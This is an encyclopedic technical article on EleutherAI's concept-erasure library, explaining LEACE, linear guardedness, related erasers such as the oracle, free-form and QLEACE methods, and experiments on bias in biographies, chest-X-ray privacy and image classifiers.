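# EleutherAI's concept-erasure library: LEACE and related tools for removing concepts from neural representations

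## The library and its definition of erasure

concept-erasure is an open-source Python library for editing the internal vectors of neural networks. After the edit, no linear model can read a chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group best known for its open language models, released the library in 2023 for researchers who want a classifier to ignore a protected attribute, or who want to find out whether a model relies on some property of its input.

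*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the library's main method, used a collection of short online biographies, each labelled with its subject's gender and profession. BERT, a language model from Google, turns each biography into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a simple classifier predicts the profession from that vector. The vector also contains information about gender, although BERT was not explicitly trained to record it, and the classifier can become more likely to predict "surgeon" for men and "nurse" for women. The library computes a small change to every vector that prevents linear models from detecting gender and keeps most of the information the classifier needs to predict professions.

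The representation, written X, is a list of d numbers called components. The concept, here gender, is written Z and has k classes. Z is a vector of k entries, with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. A probe is a classifier trained on representations to test whether they contain the concept. A linear probe only multiplies each component by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant.

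Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means. If a component of X tends to be higher in biographies of women, it has a positive covariance with the entry of Z that marks women. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ contains the covariance of each component of X with each entry of Z.

### Why people erase concepts

Fairness was the original motive for concept erasure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave hiring and loan approval as examples of decisions that should not depend on the applicant's race, gender or age. They removed the attribute from the vectors that enter a trained network's last layer, then retrained only that layer. They noted that a classifier blind to an attribute may still fail other standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, and that gender can be undetectable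 across a whole dataset but still detectable within a subgroup, such as nurses.

The other motive is to understand models. A successful probe proves that a representation contains information such as part of speech, but the network may never use it. A more direct test of use is to remove the information and check whether the network gets worse at its task. The edit must leave everything else alone, because otherwise the drop in performance could come from other changes to the representation. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, make this criticism of earlier studies that removed many directions from a representation to erase one attribute.

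### Earlier methods

Those studies used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier used from the data, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. On GloVe vectors, which represent single words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

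Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, recast the problem as a game. One player chooses a projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other chooses the linear predictor that does best on what is left. The set of allowed projections is hard to search, so their method, R-LACE, widens it to a convex set and alternates small gradient steps between the two players. They also explain why INLP can remove too much. In linear regression, INLP starts by deleting the weight vector of the best regressor, but deleting the vector of covariances between input and target would have removed the concept in one step.

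Spectral attribute removal (SAL) works directly on the cross-covariance matrix between the representation and the concept. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) apply a singular value decomposition to this matrix to rank directions in the representation by how strongly they covary with the concept. They then remove the top directions, using a threshold on the singular values to choose how many.

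Mean projection is even simpler. For two classes, Haghighatkhah and colleagues compute the average vector of each class and remove the direction that joins the averages. For k classes, this takes k − 1 projections. On the gender task, one projection was enough, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

With two classes and centred data, SAL and mean projection remove the same direction, because the cross-covariance matrix contains only the difference between the class means. Neither paper proved that removing this direction stops every linear model from recovering the concept, and definitions of successful erasure varied. Under INLP's definition, an attribute was guarded if no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the majority class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted the errors of the best possible linear classifier. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness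 and its Implications*, measured how many bits a log-linear model could extract about the concept, and required that number to be below some small ε.

### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues define erasure in terms of loss. A loss function L(η, z) measures how bad a prediction η is when the true class is z. It is convex in η if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. People normally train linear classifiers with convex losses, such as log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines. The number of classification errors is not a convex loss.

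For any representation and any such loss there is a lowest expected loss that linear predictors WX + b can reach. X linearly guards Z if, for every non-negative convex loss, this minimum is as high as any representation at all could make it. In other words, X is among the worst possible inputs for a linear model that wants to predict Z. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following five conditions are equivalent:

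1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant guess, meaning a guess that ignores X.
3. Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
4. Every component of X has zero covariance with every component of Z, so Σ_XZ = 0.
5. Every linear predictor shows statistical parity, meaning that its average output is the same for every class.

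This list turns a claim about infinitely many models and losses into something a computer can check in one pass over the data. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short and rests on Jensen's inequality, which is the statement about averages in the definition of convexity. Take any linear predictor and look at its expected loss within class i:

E[L(WX + b, i) | Z = i] ≥ L(E[WX + b | Z = i], i) = L(W·E[X | Z = i] + b, i) = L(W·E[X] + b, i)

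The inequality is Jensen's. The first equality holds because the predictor is linear, and the second because the class means are equal. The final expression is the loss of a constant guess, W·E[X] + b, which is the same for every class. Averaging over the classes shows that this constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

Equal class means are also necessary, and log loss alone is enough to show this. The best constant guess predicts each class with its true frequency and corresponds to setting the weights W to zero. At that point, the gradient of the log loss with respect to W is the negative of the cross-covariance matrix. If any covariance is not zero, some small change in W lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not optimal. The covariance between a component of the representation and the label's entry for class i equals the frequency of class i times the difference between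 that component's class mean and overall mean. The covariances are therefore all zero only when the class means are equal.

The theorem also shows that two older methods can achieve full linear guardedness. Mean projection does so because it makes the class means equal, and SAL does so if it drops every direction with a non-zero singular value. How to achieve guardedness with the least damage to the representations was still an open problem in 2023, and LEACE, the library's central eraser, solves it.

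### What the guarantee leaves out

A linear rule can still beat chance even when "no linear model can predict the concept" in the sense used here. Suppose a representation has a single component. In class 0 it is −1 three-quarters of the time and +3 otherwise. In class 1 it is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so all five conditions hold. But if the classes are equally common, the rule "guess class 1 if the number is positive" is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

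The proof still holds. A convex loss increases more for a confident mistake than it decreases for a modest success, and here the mistakes are three times as far from zero as the successes. With equally common classes, the best constant guess has a log loss of 0.693. A predictor that uses the number itself as its score has a log loss of 0.997, even though it is right more often. A logistic regression on this data would therefore settle on a weight of zero, while someone who picked a cut-off by counting errors would find the rule immediately. The gap can also be much larger. If 99 in 100 values in one class are −1 and the last is +99, with the signs reversed for the other class, the same rule is 99% accurate.

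Statistical parity here means only that the average score is equal across the two classes. In this example the averages are equal, but 75% of class 1 scores above zero and only 25% of class 0 does. If everyone who scores above zero gets a job interview, applicants in class 1 are three times as likely to get one.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already noticed that equalising class means can do little to stop a classifier when a few outliers drag a class mean away from the bulk of the class. They proposed a version that uses a multidimensional median instead, and proved a lower bound on the errors a classifier must then make, but the median is impractical to compute in hundreds of dimensions. They recommend using the mean in practice, and their results suggest that outliers are mostly a theoretical problem for word vectors. After mean projection, a linear classifier predicted gender with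 34.1% accuracy, about what guessing among three classes would give. Users would need to measure whether other representations behave as well.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical-image embeddings, describes two further limits. First, equal means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5, where AUROC is the chance that a random member of class 1 gets a higher score than a random member of class 0. In the example above, the raw number has an AUROC of 0.56. Second, an eraser equalises the means of the sample used to fit it, but the means of new data will be close, not identical. A probe's failure on the fitting sample confirms little more than the algebra, so a proper test needs held-out data.

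Another difficulty for the fairness use is that the predictions of a linear classifier trained on guarded representations can still leak the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved, under certain assumptions, that this cannot happen when both the concept and the classifier's task have two classes, but it can happen with more classes. For example, suppose four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with women in two diagonally opposite quadrants and men in the other two. The means for women and men coincide, so gender is linearly guarded. A four-way linear classifier can still identify the quadrant, which completely reveals gender. Profession prediction has many classes, so predictions from the biographies could in principle leak gender in this way.

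### Releases, documentation and upkeep

EleutherAI created the repository on 6 May 2023 and published it with the paper that June. Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph, Shauli Ravfogel, Ryan Cotterell, Edward Raff and Stella Biderman wrote the paper. Ravfogel and Cotterell had worked on R-LACE, and Ravfogel had worked on INLP before that. The code is under the permissive MIT licence and needs Python 3.10 or later.

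Most users install the library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In version 0.0.1, according to PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, a single class, ConceptEraser, collected the statistics and applied the edit. By version 0.2.4, the latest on PyPI, EleutherAI had split this work between LeaceFitter and LeaceEraser. The example in the README, the repository's front page, also tests the theorem. It trains a logistic regression on 2,048 artificial points, checks that the largest weight exceeds 0.1, erases the concept, trains again and checks that every weight is below 0.0001.

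The README covers only part of the library. It explains the two LEACE classes and, briefly, the code for erasing a concept at every layer of a language model, which EleutherAI calls "a bit messy right now" and has written only for the LLaMA and GPT-NeoX model families. It leaves out two other erasers, which EleutherAI describes in blog posts. *Oracle LEACE* covers the one that uses true labels, and *Free Form LEACE* covers the one that isn't restricted to affine edits. The gap matters most for the label-based eraser, because the README omits the blog post's warning against training deep networks on that eraser's output.

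Development has stopped or nearly stopped. The last PyPI release was on 10 January 2024. The repository's metadata, under EleutherAI's *concept-erasure* (2023), show a last push on 27 January 2025, so the PyPI package may lack later changes. In March 2025 the repository had four open issues and EleutherAI had not archived it. A May 2026 snapshot, SourcePulse's *concept-erasure*, lists the last commit as a year old and shows no new issues or pull requests in the preceding 30 days. The package was still one of EleutherAI's six projects on PyPI in July 2026.

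## LEACE: the smallest affine edit

An affine eraser multiplies a representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b, so r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant leaves covariances unchanged, so the edited representation has cross-covariance PΣ_XZ with the concept. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which also removes all other information. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the matrix that minimizes the mean squared distance between the original and edited representations, E‖r(X) − X‖².

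### Deriving the formula

Suppose first that X has mean zero. The proof in *LEACE* treats each component of the edited vector PX as a separate problem. Component i is a weighted sum of the components of X, with the weights given by row i of P. The problem is to find the weighted sum closest to the original component X_i among those that have zero covariance with the concept Z.

Correlations between the components of X complicate this, and whitening removes them. Let Σ_XX be the covariance matrix of X, and let S be its symmetric square root, so S·S = Σ_XX. Let S⁺, which the paper calls W, be the inverse of S, or its pseudoinverse if X does not vary in some directions. The components of S⁺X are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

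We can now rotate the axes of the whitened space so that the first few components span every direction that covaries with Z, and the rest have no covariance with it. X_i is a weighted sum of these whitened components. Because they are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the mean squared distance between X_i and any other weighted sum is the sum of the squared differences between the weights. The constraint forces the weights on the first few components to zero but doesn't restrict the others, so the best choice leaves the others unchanged.

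Putting the rows back together and allowing for a non-zero mean μ gives the LEACE formula:

r(x) = x − S Q S⁺ (x − μ)

Here Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of S⁺Σ_XZ, which contains the whitened directions that covary with the concept. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, whitens, keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x. In the earlier notation, P = I − SQS⁺ and b = μ − Pμ, so the average representation is unchanged. Erasing a concept with k classes removes at most k − 1 directions, because the entries of Z always add up to 1.

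The same solution is optimal under every norm that comes from an inner product. Under such a norm, the squared size of a change v is vᵀMv for some positive-definite matrix M. Setting M = I gives Euclidean distance. Setting M to the inverse of Σ_XX gives Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Along the axes of M, the total cost is a weighted sum of the costs of the separate row problems. Each row has its own coefficients and constraint, so each row's cost can be minimised independently. LEACE minimises all of them, so it minimises the sum for any positive weights.

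With two classes, LEACE moves each vector along the line that joins the class means, by an amount proportional to the least-squares prediction of the concept from that vector. Mean projection moves vectors along the same line, but it bases the amount only on the vector's position along that line and ignores information about the concept in other directions.

### A four-point example

The paper illustrates the difference with a two-component example. The first component, X₁, and the concept, Z, are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The second component is X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z, so Σ_XZ = (0, 1), and the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 requires only that the second column of P be zero.

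An orthogonal projection meets this condition by setting X₂ to zero. But X₁ has no information about Z and some about X₂, so an eraser can use X₁ to rebuild part of X₂. LEACE replaces X₂ with an estimate of it computed from X₁.

| Original point | Z | After orthogonal projection | Squared change | After LEACE | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
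| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |

The mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. Both erase the concept completely here, because each remaining location holds one point from each class.

The formula gives the same matrix. The covariance matrix, written row by row, is Σ_XX = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], and the remaining steps are:

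- S = (1/√5) · [[2, 1], [1, 3]]
- S⁺ = (1/√5) · [[3, −1], [−1, 2]]
- S⁺Σ_XZ = (1/√5) · (−1, 2), which has length 1
- Q = (1/5) · [[1, −2], [−2, 4]]
- SQS⁺ = [[0, 0], [−1, 1]]
- P = I − SQS⁺ = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

The second row of SQS⁺ shows that LEACE subtracts X₂ − X₁ from the second component. That difference is exactly Z.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest one in a given subspace. Guardedness requires only that P send certain directions to zero, so LEACE can choose the subspace where the edited vectors land. Its projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points at a slant to that subspace. An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, for example from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and some language models need a correction for this.

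### LeaceFitter and LeaceEraser

The formula needs only the mean of X, its covariance matrix and its cross-covariance with Z. The library's LeaceFitter class accumulates these statistics one batch at a time through its update() method, so the full dataset never has to be in memory. It computes the eraser only when the user accesses the .eraser property.

The fitter's memory use grows with d² because it stores a d × d covariance matrix, which has about 590,000 entries for a representation with 768 components. The finished LeaceEraser's memory use grows only with dk, because SQS⁺ has rank at most k and factors into a d × k matrix and a k × d matrix. With 768 components and two classes, these hold about 3,000 numbers in total. The documentation on PyPI suggests discarding the fitter once the eraser exists. Users with all their data in memory can skip the fitter and call LeaceEraser.fit directly.

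In the README's test, logistic regression learns near-zero weights after erasure. The test fits the eraser and the regression on the same points, so it checks the code but doesn't measure how well the erasure works on new data.

The same formula also works when the concept Z is any vector of real numbers, such as a person's age, rather than a category. However, the guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared loss.

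### Gender in biographies

The paper's fairness experiment uses the biographies' BERT vectors, taken from the last layer of the frozen model. Belrose and colleagues first erased gender from the vectors and trained logistic regression to recover it. They ran two older methods, INLP and R-LACE, at eight settings that removed between 1 and 100 directions. LEACE removed one direction and was the only method that reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

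They then measured the effect on a logistic regression that predicts profession. To quantify bias, they compared the classifier's true positive rate for women and men in each profession, meaning the share of people in that profession whom it correctly assigns to it. They then took the root mean square of these differences across professions. They also checked whether the differences correlated with the share of women in each profession, as they would if the classifier relied on stereotypes.

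| | Profession accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not reported |

The middle row must describe a classifier trained before the erasure, since the paper reports refitting as a separate step. For that classifier, erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

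This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only averages across the whole dataset. The gap in true positive rates compares women and men within one profession, where their average representations can still differ after erasure. Refitting lets the classifier use those differences when they help predict professions. The smaller gap is relevant to someone who inserts LEACE into a finished model and leaves the later weights unchanged. Someone who shares edited vectors for others to train on should expect something closer to the larger gap.

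### Preserving the task signal

LEACE makes the smallest edit overall, but it doesn't account for which information the task needs. If the task label covaries with the concept, the edit can also remove part of the task signal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which makes the smallest edit that removes all covariance with the concept, as LEACE does, while keeping the representation's covariance with the task label exactly the same.

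In the four-point example, suppose a task label Y copies X₁ half the time and Z the other half. Its covariance is 0.5 with X₁ and 1 with X₂. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which reduces the second covariance to 0.5. SPLINCE replaces X₂ with 2X₁, which restores it to 1 but raises the mean squared change from 1 to 2. No edit can erase the concept and preserve the task label's covariance if both covary with X along the same direction, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

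Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperforms earlier methods on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in how models interpret pronouns. This advantage can disappear when a new linear model is trained on the edited representations. In the example, both erasers leave only X₁, at different scales, and a new linear model can compensate by changing its weights. More generally, when the concept has two classes, LEACE and SPLINCE send the same direction to zero, so linear models retrained to their optimum without regularisation make identical predictions on either output. On hospital X-rays, He and colleagues found that the results of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE should therefore help mainly when the later layers stay fixed, or when regularisation penalises the large weights a new model would need.

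### Leakage within a task class

He and colleagues examine what linear models can still learn about an attribute among people with the same task label. In their setting, a hospital shares image embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. Chest tubes and pneumothorax are closely associated in the dataset, where 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube.

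Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess the tube status fairly well without seeing the embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation and regard it as permitted because the hospital chose to support the diagnosis. They use "conditional leakage" for anything more the embedding reveals about tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

They prove that linear guardedness over the whole population makes some conditional leakage unavoidable whenever the task and the attribute are associated and the embedding keeps a linear task signal. For example, suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the score must still separate the two diagnoses by 1, it must drop by 0.77 for every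 image with a tube. An untreated pneumothorax still averages 1, but a treated one now averages only 0.23, so the score reveals the tube within each diagnosis. It also becomes worse at detecting pneumothorax in treated patients. SPLINCE has the same problem because it enforces the same guardedness and keeps the task signal by design.

Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the covariance between the embedding and the attribute separately within each task class. It is LEACE applied to a concept with two columns, one per diagnosis. Each column contains the tube label minus its average for that diagnosis, with 0 for images that have the other diagnosis. LeaceFitter accepts concepts that are not categories, so it should be able to fit TC-LEACE without new code. Fitting requires both labels, but the result is a single affine map that the hospital can apply to new images without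 either label.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand and embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. He and his colleagues kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. They fitted the erasers on one part, trained attackers on another and tested the attackers on the rest. The attackers were given the diagnosis and predicted whether a tube was present. Their score is the average of the AUROCs computed within each diagnosis, so 0.5 is chance.

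| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model detecting pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear attacker detecting tube, within diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best attacker detecting tube, within diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made pneumothorax harder to detect with a linear model, and TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of that loss. The best attacker, which could be a small neural network, did about equally well against both methods. Neither method's guarantee covers neural networks. As the proof predicts, LEACE did the most damage when a linear model had to tell a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither condition, with AUROC for those pairs falling from about 0.95 to 0.61.

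A common way to audit an eraser would have missed the leakage. After LEACE, an attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved using the diagnosis alone. A hospital that compared only these two scores could conclude that the embeddings disclosed nothing beyond what the diagnosis already reveals.

TC-LEACE's guarantee holds only on the data used to fit it, so the linear attacker's score of 0.624 doesn't contradict it. Only about 100 fitting images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions reliably. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released embeddings themselves, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. Small samples therefore don't fully explain the remaining leakage under LEACE.

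TC-LEACE helps less when the task and the attribute are weakly related. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, with four image models. Most pairs were weakly associated. TC-LEACE reduced the average loss, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It removed about two-thirds of the targeted loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs, and did slightly worse than LEACE in the least associated third, where it can remove two directions instead of one. Using the original embeddings, the researchers' formula also predicted most of the loss LEACE caused, so a user can estimate the loss before choosing an eraser.

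The choice also depends on the kind of fairness a user wants. LEACE equalises average scores between groups over the whole population, which suits a user who wants women and men to have the same average hiring score. TC-LEACE equalises them among people with the same true label, which is closer to the biography experiment's comparison of women and men in the same profession. It does not equalise them over the whole population, so a linear model can still predict the attribute through its association with the task.

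Another approach separates the task from the concept before erasure. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE to measure how entangled two concepts are by erasing one and recording how much worse a probe becomes at predicting the other. Because their version of LEACE is differentiable, they can train a transformation of the representation that reduces this interference. Applying this transformation before existing erasure methods raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the erased concept. Unlike LEACE, the transformation has no closed-form solution and requires iterative optimisation.

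### Use in a fairness toolkit

At least one fairness toolkit, DetoxAI (Stępka, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, 2025), includes LEACE. It is an open-source Python library for reducing bias in trained image classifiers, and its source code imports LeaceEraser from concept-erasure. The user chooses one or more layers. The toolkit records their outputs, flattens each output into a vector and fits an eraser on up to 15,000 examples. It then attaches the eraser to the layer, so that every later input passes through it. The classifier's weights stay fixed, as they did in the biography experiment before refitting.

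Flattening makes early layers of an image network impractical to edit. A layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid has 200,704 components, and its covariance matrix would need about 160 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Even when a large layer fits in memory, 15,000 examples may be too few, since He and colleagues estimate that the squared difference between class means on new data grows with the ratio of components to fitting examples.

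When a user selects several layers, DetoxAI fits every eraser on outputs from the unedited network and then switches them on together. Each eraser changes the inputs to the layers after it, so later erasers run on data with different statistics from the data they were fitted on. Belrose and colleagues warn that this procedure may fail to erase the concept fully, and they fit their own erasers one layer at a time.

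## Other erasers, and what nonlinear models can still recover

LEACE makes the smallest edit possible for an affine function of the representation. Two other erasers in the library don't have that restriction and can make smaller edits. The oracle eraser also uses each input's true label, and the free-form eraser can be any function of the representation. Both achieve linear guardedness, but neither is guaranteed to stop nonlinear models from recovering the concept. The oracle eraser can even make the concept easier for nonlinear models to learn.

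### The oracle and free-form erasers

Rearranging the LEACE formula gives it the same form as the other two:

r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_GG⁺ (G − E[G])

Here G is a prediction of the concept, Σ_GG is the covariance matrix of G, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The erasers differ only in G.

| Eraser | G | Needed for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | the best linear prediction of Z from x | x |
| Free-form | f(x) = E[Z \| X = x], the probability of each class given x | x and a model of f |
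| Oracle | the true label Z | x and its label |

With two classes, the mean squared change is the squared length of Σ_XZ divided by the variance of G. The true label varies at least as much as f(x), which varies at least as much as a linear prediction, so the oracle eraser makes the smallest edit and LEACE the largest. All three coincide when a linear function of x gives the label exactly, as in the four-point example.

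EleutherAI derives the oracle eraser by treating each component of X as a vector in a space of random variables, where zero covariance corresponds to a right angle. The closest vector at right angles to the labels is what remains of the component after a least-squares regression on Z. This reverses the usual regression, since it predicts the representation from the label. With categories, the best prediction is the class mean, so the eraser subtracts each input's class mean and adds back the overall mean. With two classes, this is a shift along δ, the difference between the class means:

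X′ = X + (P(Z = 1) − Z) δ

If the classes are equally common, each moves half of δ towards the other.

In a separate post, EleutherAI explains why δ matters even when the labels are unreliable. Suppose a network detects the concept, or something correlated with it, using a linear score β·x + α. If this score predicts the labels better than a constant guess under any of the usual convex losses, then β·δ must be positive. Otherwise class 1 would score no higher on average than class 0, and by Jensen's inequality a constant guess would do at least as well. Adding a positive multiple of δ therefore raises every such score, and δ is the only direction that does this for all of them.

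Once fitted, the free-form eraser requires f(x) but not labels. EleutherAI says that estimating f is non-trivial in high dimensions and suggests training a neural network to do it. The library's example is a toy problem with a known formula for f. An imperfect estimate weakens the guarantee, because its covariance with Z may not match Σ_GG, so some covariance with the concept can remain after the edit.

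### How an eraser can backfire

Suppose a representation has one component and two equally common classes. The component is 0 three-quarters of the time in class 0 and one-quarter of the time in class 1, and is otherwise 1. The best possible classifier guesses the class whose label equals the component's value, and is right 75% of the time. The class means are 1/4 and 3/4, so the oracle eraser adds 1/4 to every value in class 0 and subtracts 1/4 from every value in class 1.

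| Class | Original value | Share of all inputs | After oracle eraser | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Both classes now average 1/2, so linear guardedness holds. But the classes no longer share any value, so a nonlinear model that learns which values belong to which class classifies every input correctly. LEACE can equalise the means only by mapping every input to 1/2, which limits a classifier to 50% accuracy. LEACE's mean squared change is 1/4, four times the oracle eraser's.

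The data processing inequality explains the difference: a function of X alone can't contain more information about Z than X does. LEACE and the free-form eraser are functions of X alone, so they can't add any. The oracle eraser also takes the label as input, so its output can reveal that label. In the example, the representation starts with 0.19 bits of information about the class. The oracle eraser raises this to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes, and LEACE lowers it to 0.

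EleutherAI calls this backfiring. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the oracle eraser's output often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI expects the eraser to be most useful inside a frozen, already trained network, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

### Erasing quadratic information

LEACE leaves differences between classes in variance and covariance, which a quadratic model can use because it can multiply pairs of components. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extended the theorem about class means to such models. If all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix, quadratic predictors do no better than a constant guess under any convex loss. For log loss, this condition is also necessary.

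Their eraser, QLEACE, moves every class to a shared mean m and a shared covariance matrix C. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. For an input from class i, with mean m_i and covariance matrix C_i, the map is:

T_i(x) = m + C_i^(−½) (C_i^½ C C_i^½)^½ C_i^(−½) (x − m_i)

The overall mean is the shared mean that changes the representations least. The shared covariance C that changes them least has no simple formula in general, so an iterative algorithm finds the matrix that solves C = p₁(C^½ C₁ C^½)^½ + … + p_k(C^½ C_k C^½)^½, where p_i is the frequency of class i and C_i is its covariance. With a single component, C^½ is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by frequency. In that case, QLEACE centres each class, rescales it to that average standard deviation and moves it to the overall mean.

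QLEACE needs the label of every input, so it can backfire too. In the example above, both classes already have the same variance, and QLEACE makes the same shift as the oracle eraser. Quirke and Belrose explain the danger for images. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside a box. QLEACE stretches and skews this box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network can identify the class from the box's shape.

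ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) avoids this by applying one map to every input. It first applies LEACE, then finds the direction in which some class's covariance matrix differs most from the average of the class matrices, projects that direction out, recomputes the matrices and repeats. It can't add information about the label, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. Removing all of it this way could require deleting most of the representation.

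### Training image classifiers on erased data

Quirke and Belrose used these erasers to study how networks learn. Earlier work suggested that networks first learn simple statistics, such as class means and covariances, and only later more complex patterns. If so, erasing the differences between classes in these simple statistics should slow learning. They applied the erasers to three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers, and trained networks to predict the erased label. The networks ranged from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, to two modern image architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. They tested the two modern architectures only on CIFAR-10.

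They measured difficulty by prequential description length, the area under a curve of validation loss against the number of training examples. A higher value means the network needs more data to learn the task. They also tested a gradient-based method that edits the images directly until little quadratic information remains. It produces an edited dataset but no eraser for new images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after they normalised each pixel to zero mean and unit variance.

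| Architecture | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the task much harder for the MLP but cut ConvNeXt's description length by two-thirds. During training on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly from QLEACE's images than from any others. After about 16 epochs (passes through the data), their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Swin's long slow phase kept its description length high, so the backfiring would not have shown up in this measure alone. On CIFARNet, QLEACE also backfired for every two- and three-layer MLP, even though these are simple networks.

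LEACE raised the description length in every row, though for ConvNeXt the increase of 0.11 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.15. Making the networks wider did not noticeably weaken the effect. But the networks still learned to recognise the classes from what remained, only more slowly.

Quirke and Belrose urge caution with quadratic erasure and call LEACE a reliable way to make features less salient and harder to learn. In their conclusion, they attribute backfiring to all their quadratic methods, but in their detailed results they report it only for QLEACE. On the original CIFAR-10 images, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE did, even though LEACE is its first step. In the table, it leaves ConvNeXt with a slightly easier task than the unedited images, so an eraser can make the remaining information easier to learn even if it adds none.

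### What LEACE leaves in language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much a nonlinear probe recovers after LEACE. They took vectors from the middle layer of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and erased three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of chatbot responses. This gave 39 settings. In each, they trained a small neural network to predict the concept and defined leakage as its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They also measured how well another probe predicted a control concept that the edit should preserve, such as profession in the biographies.

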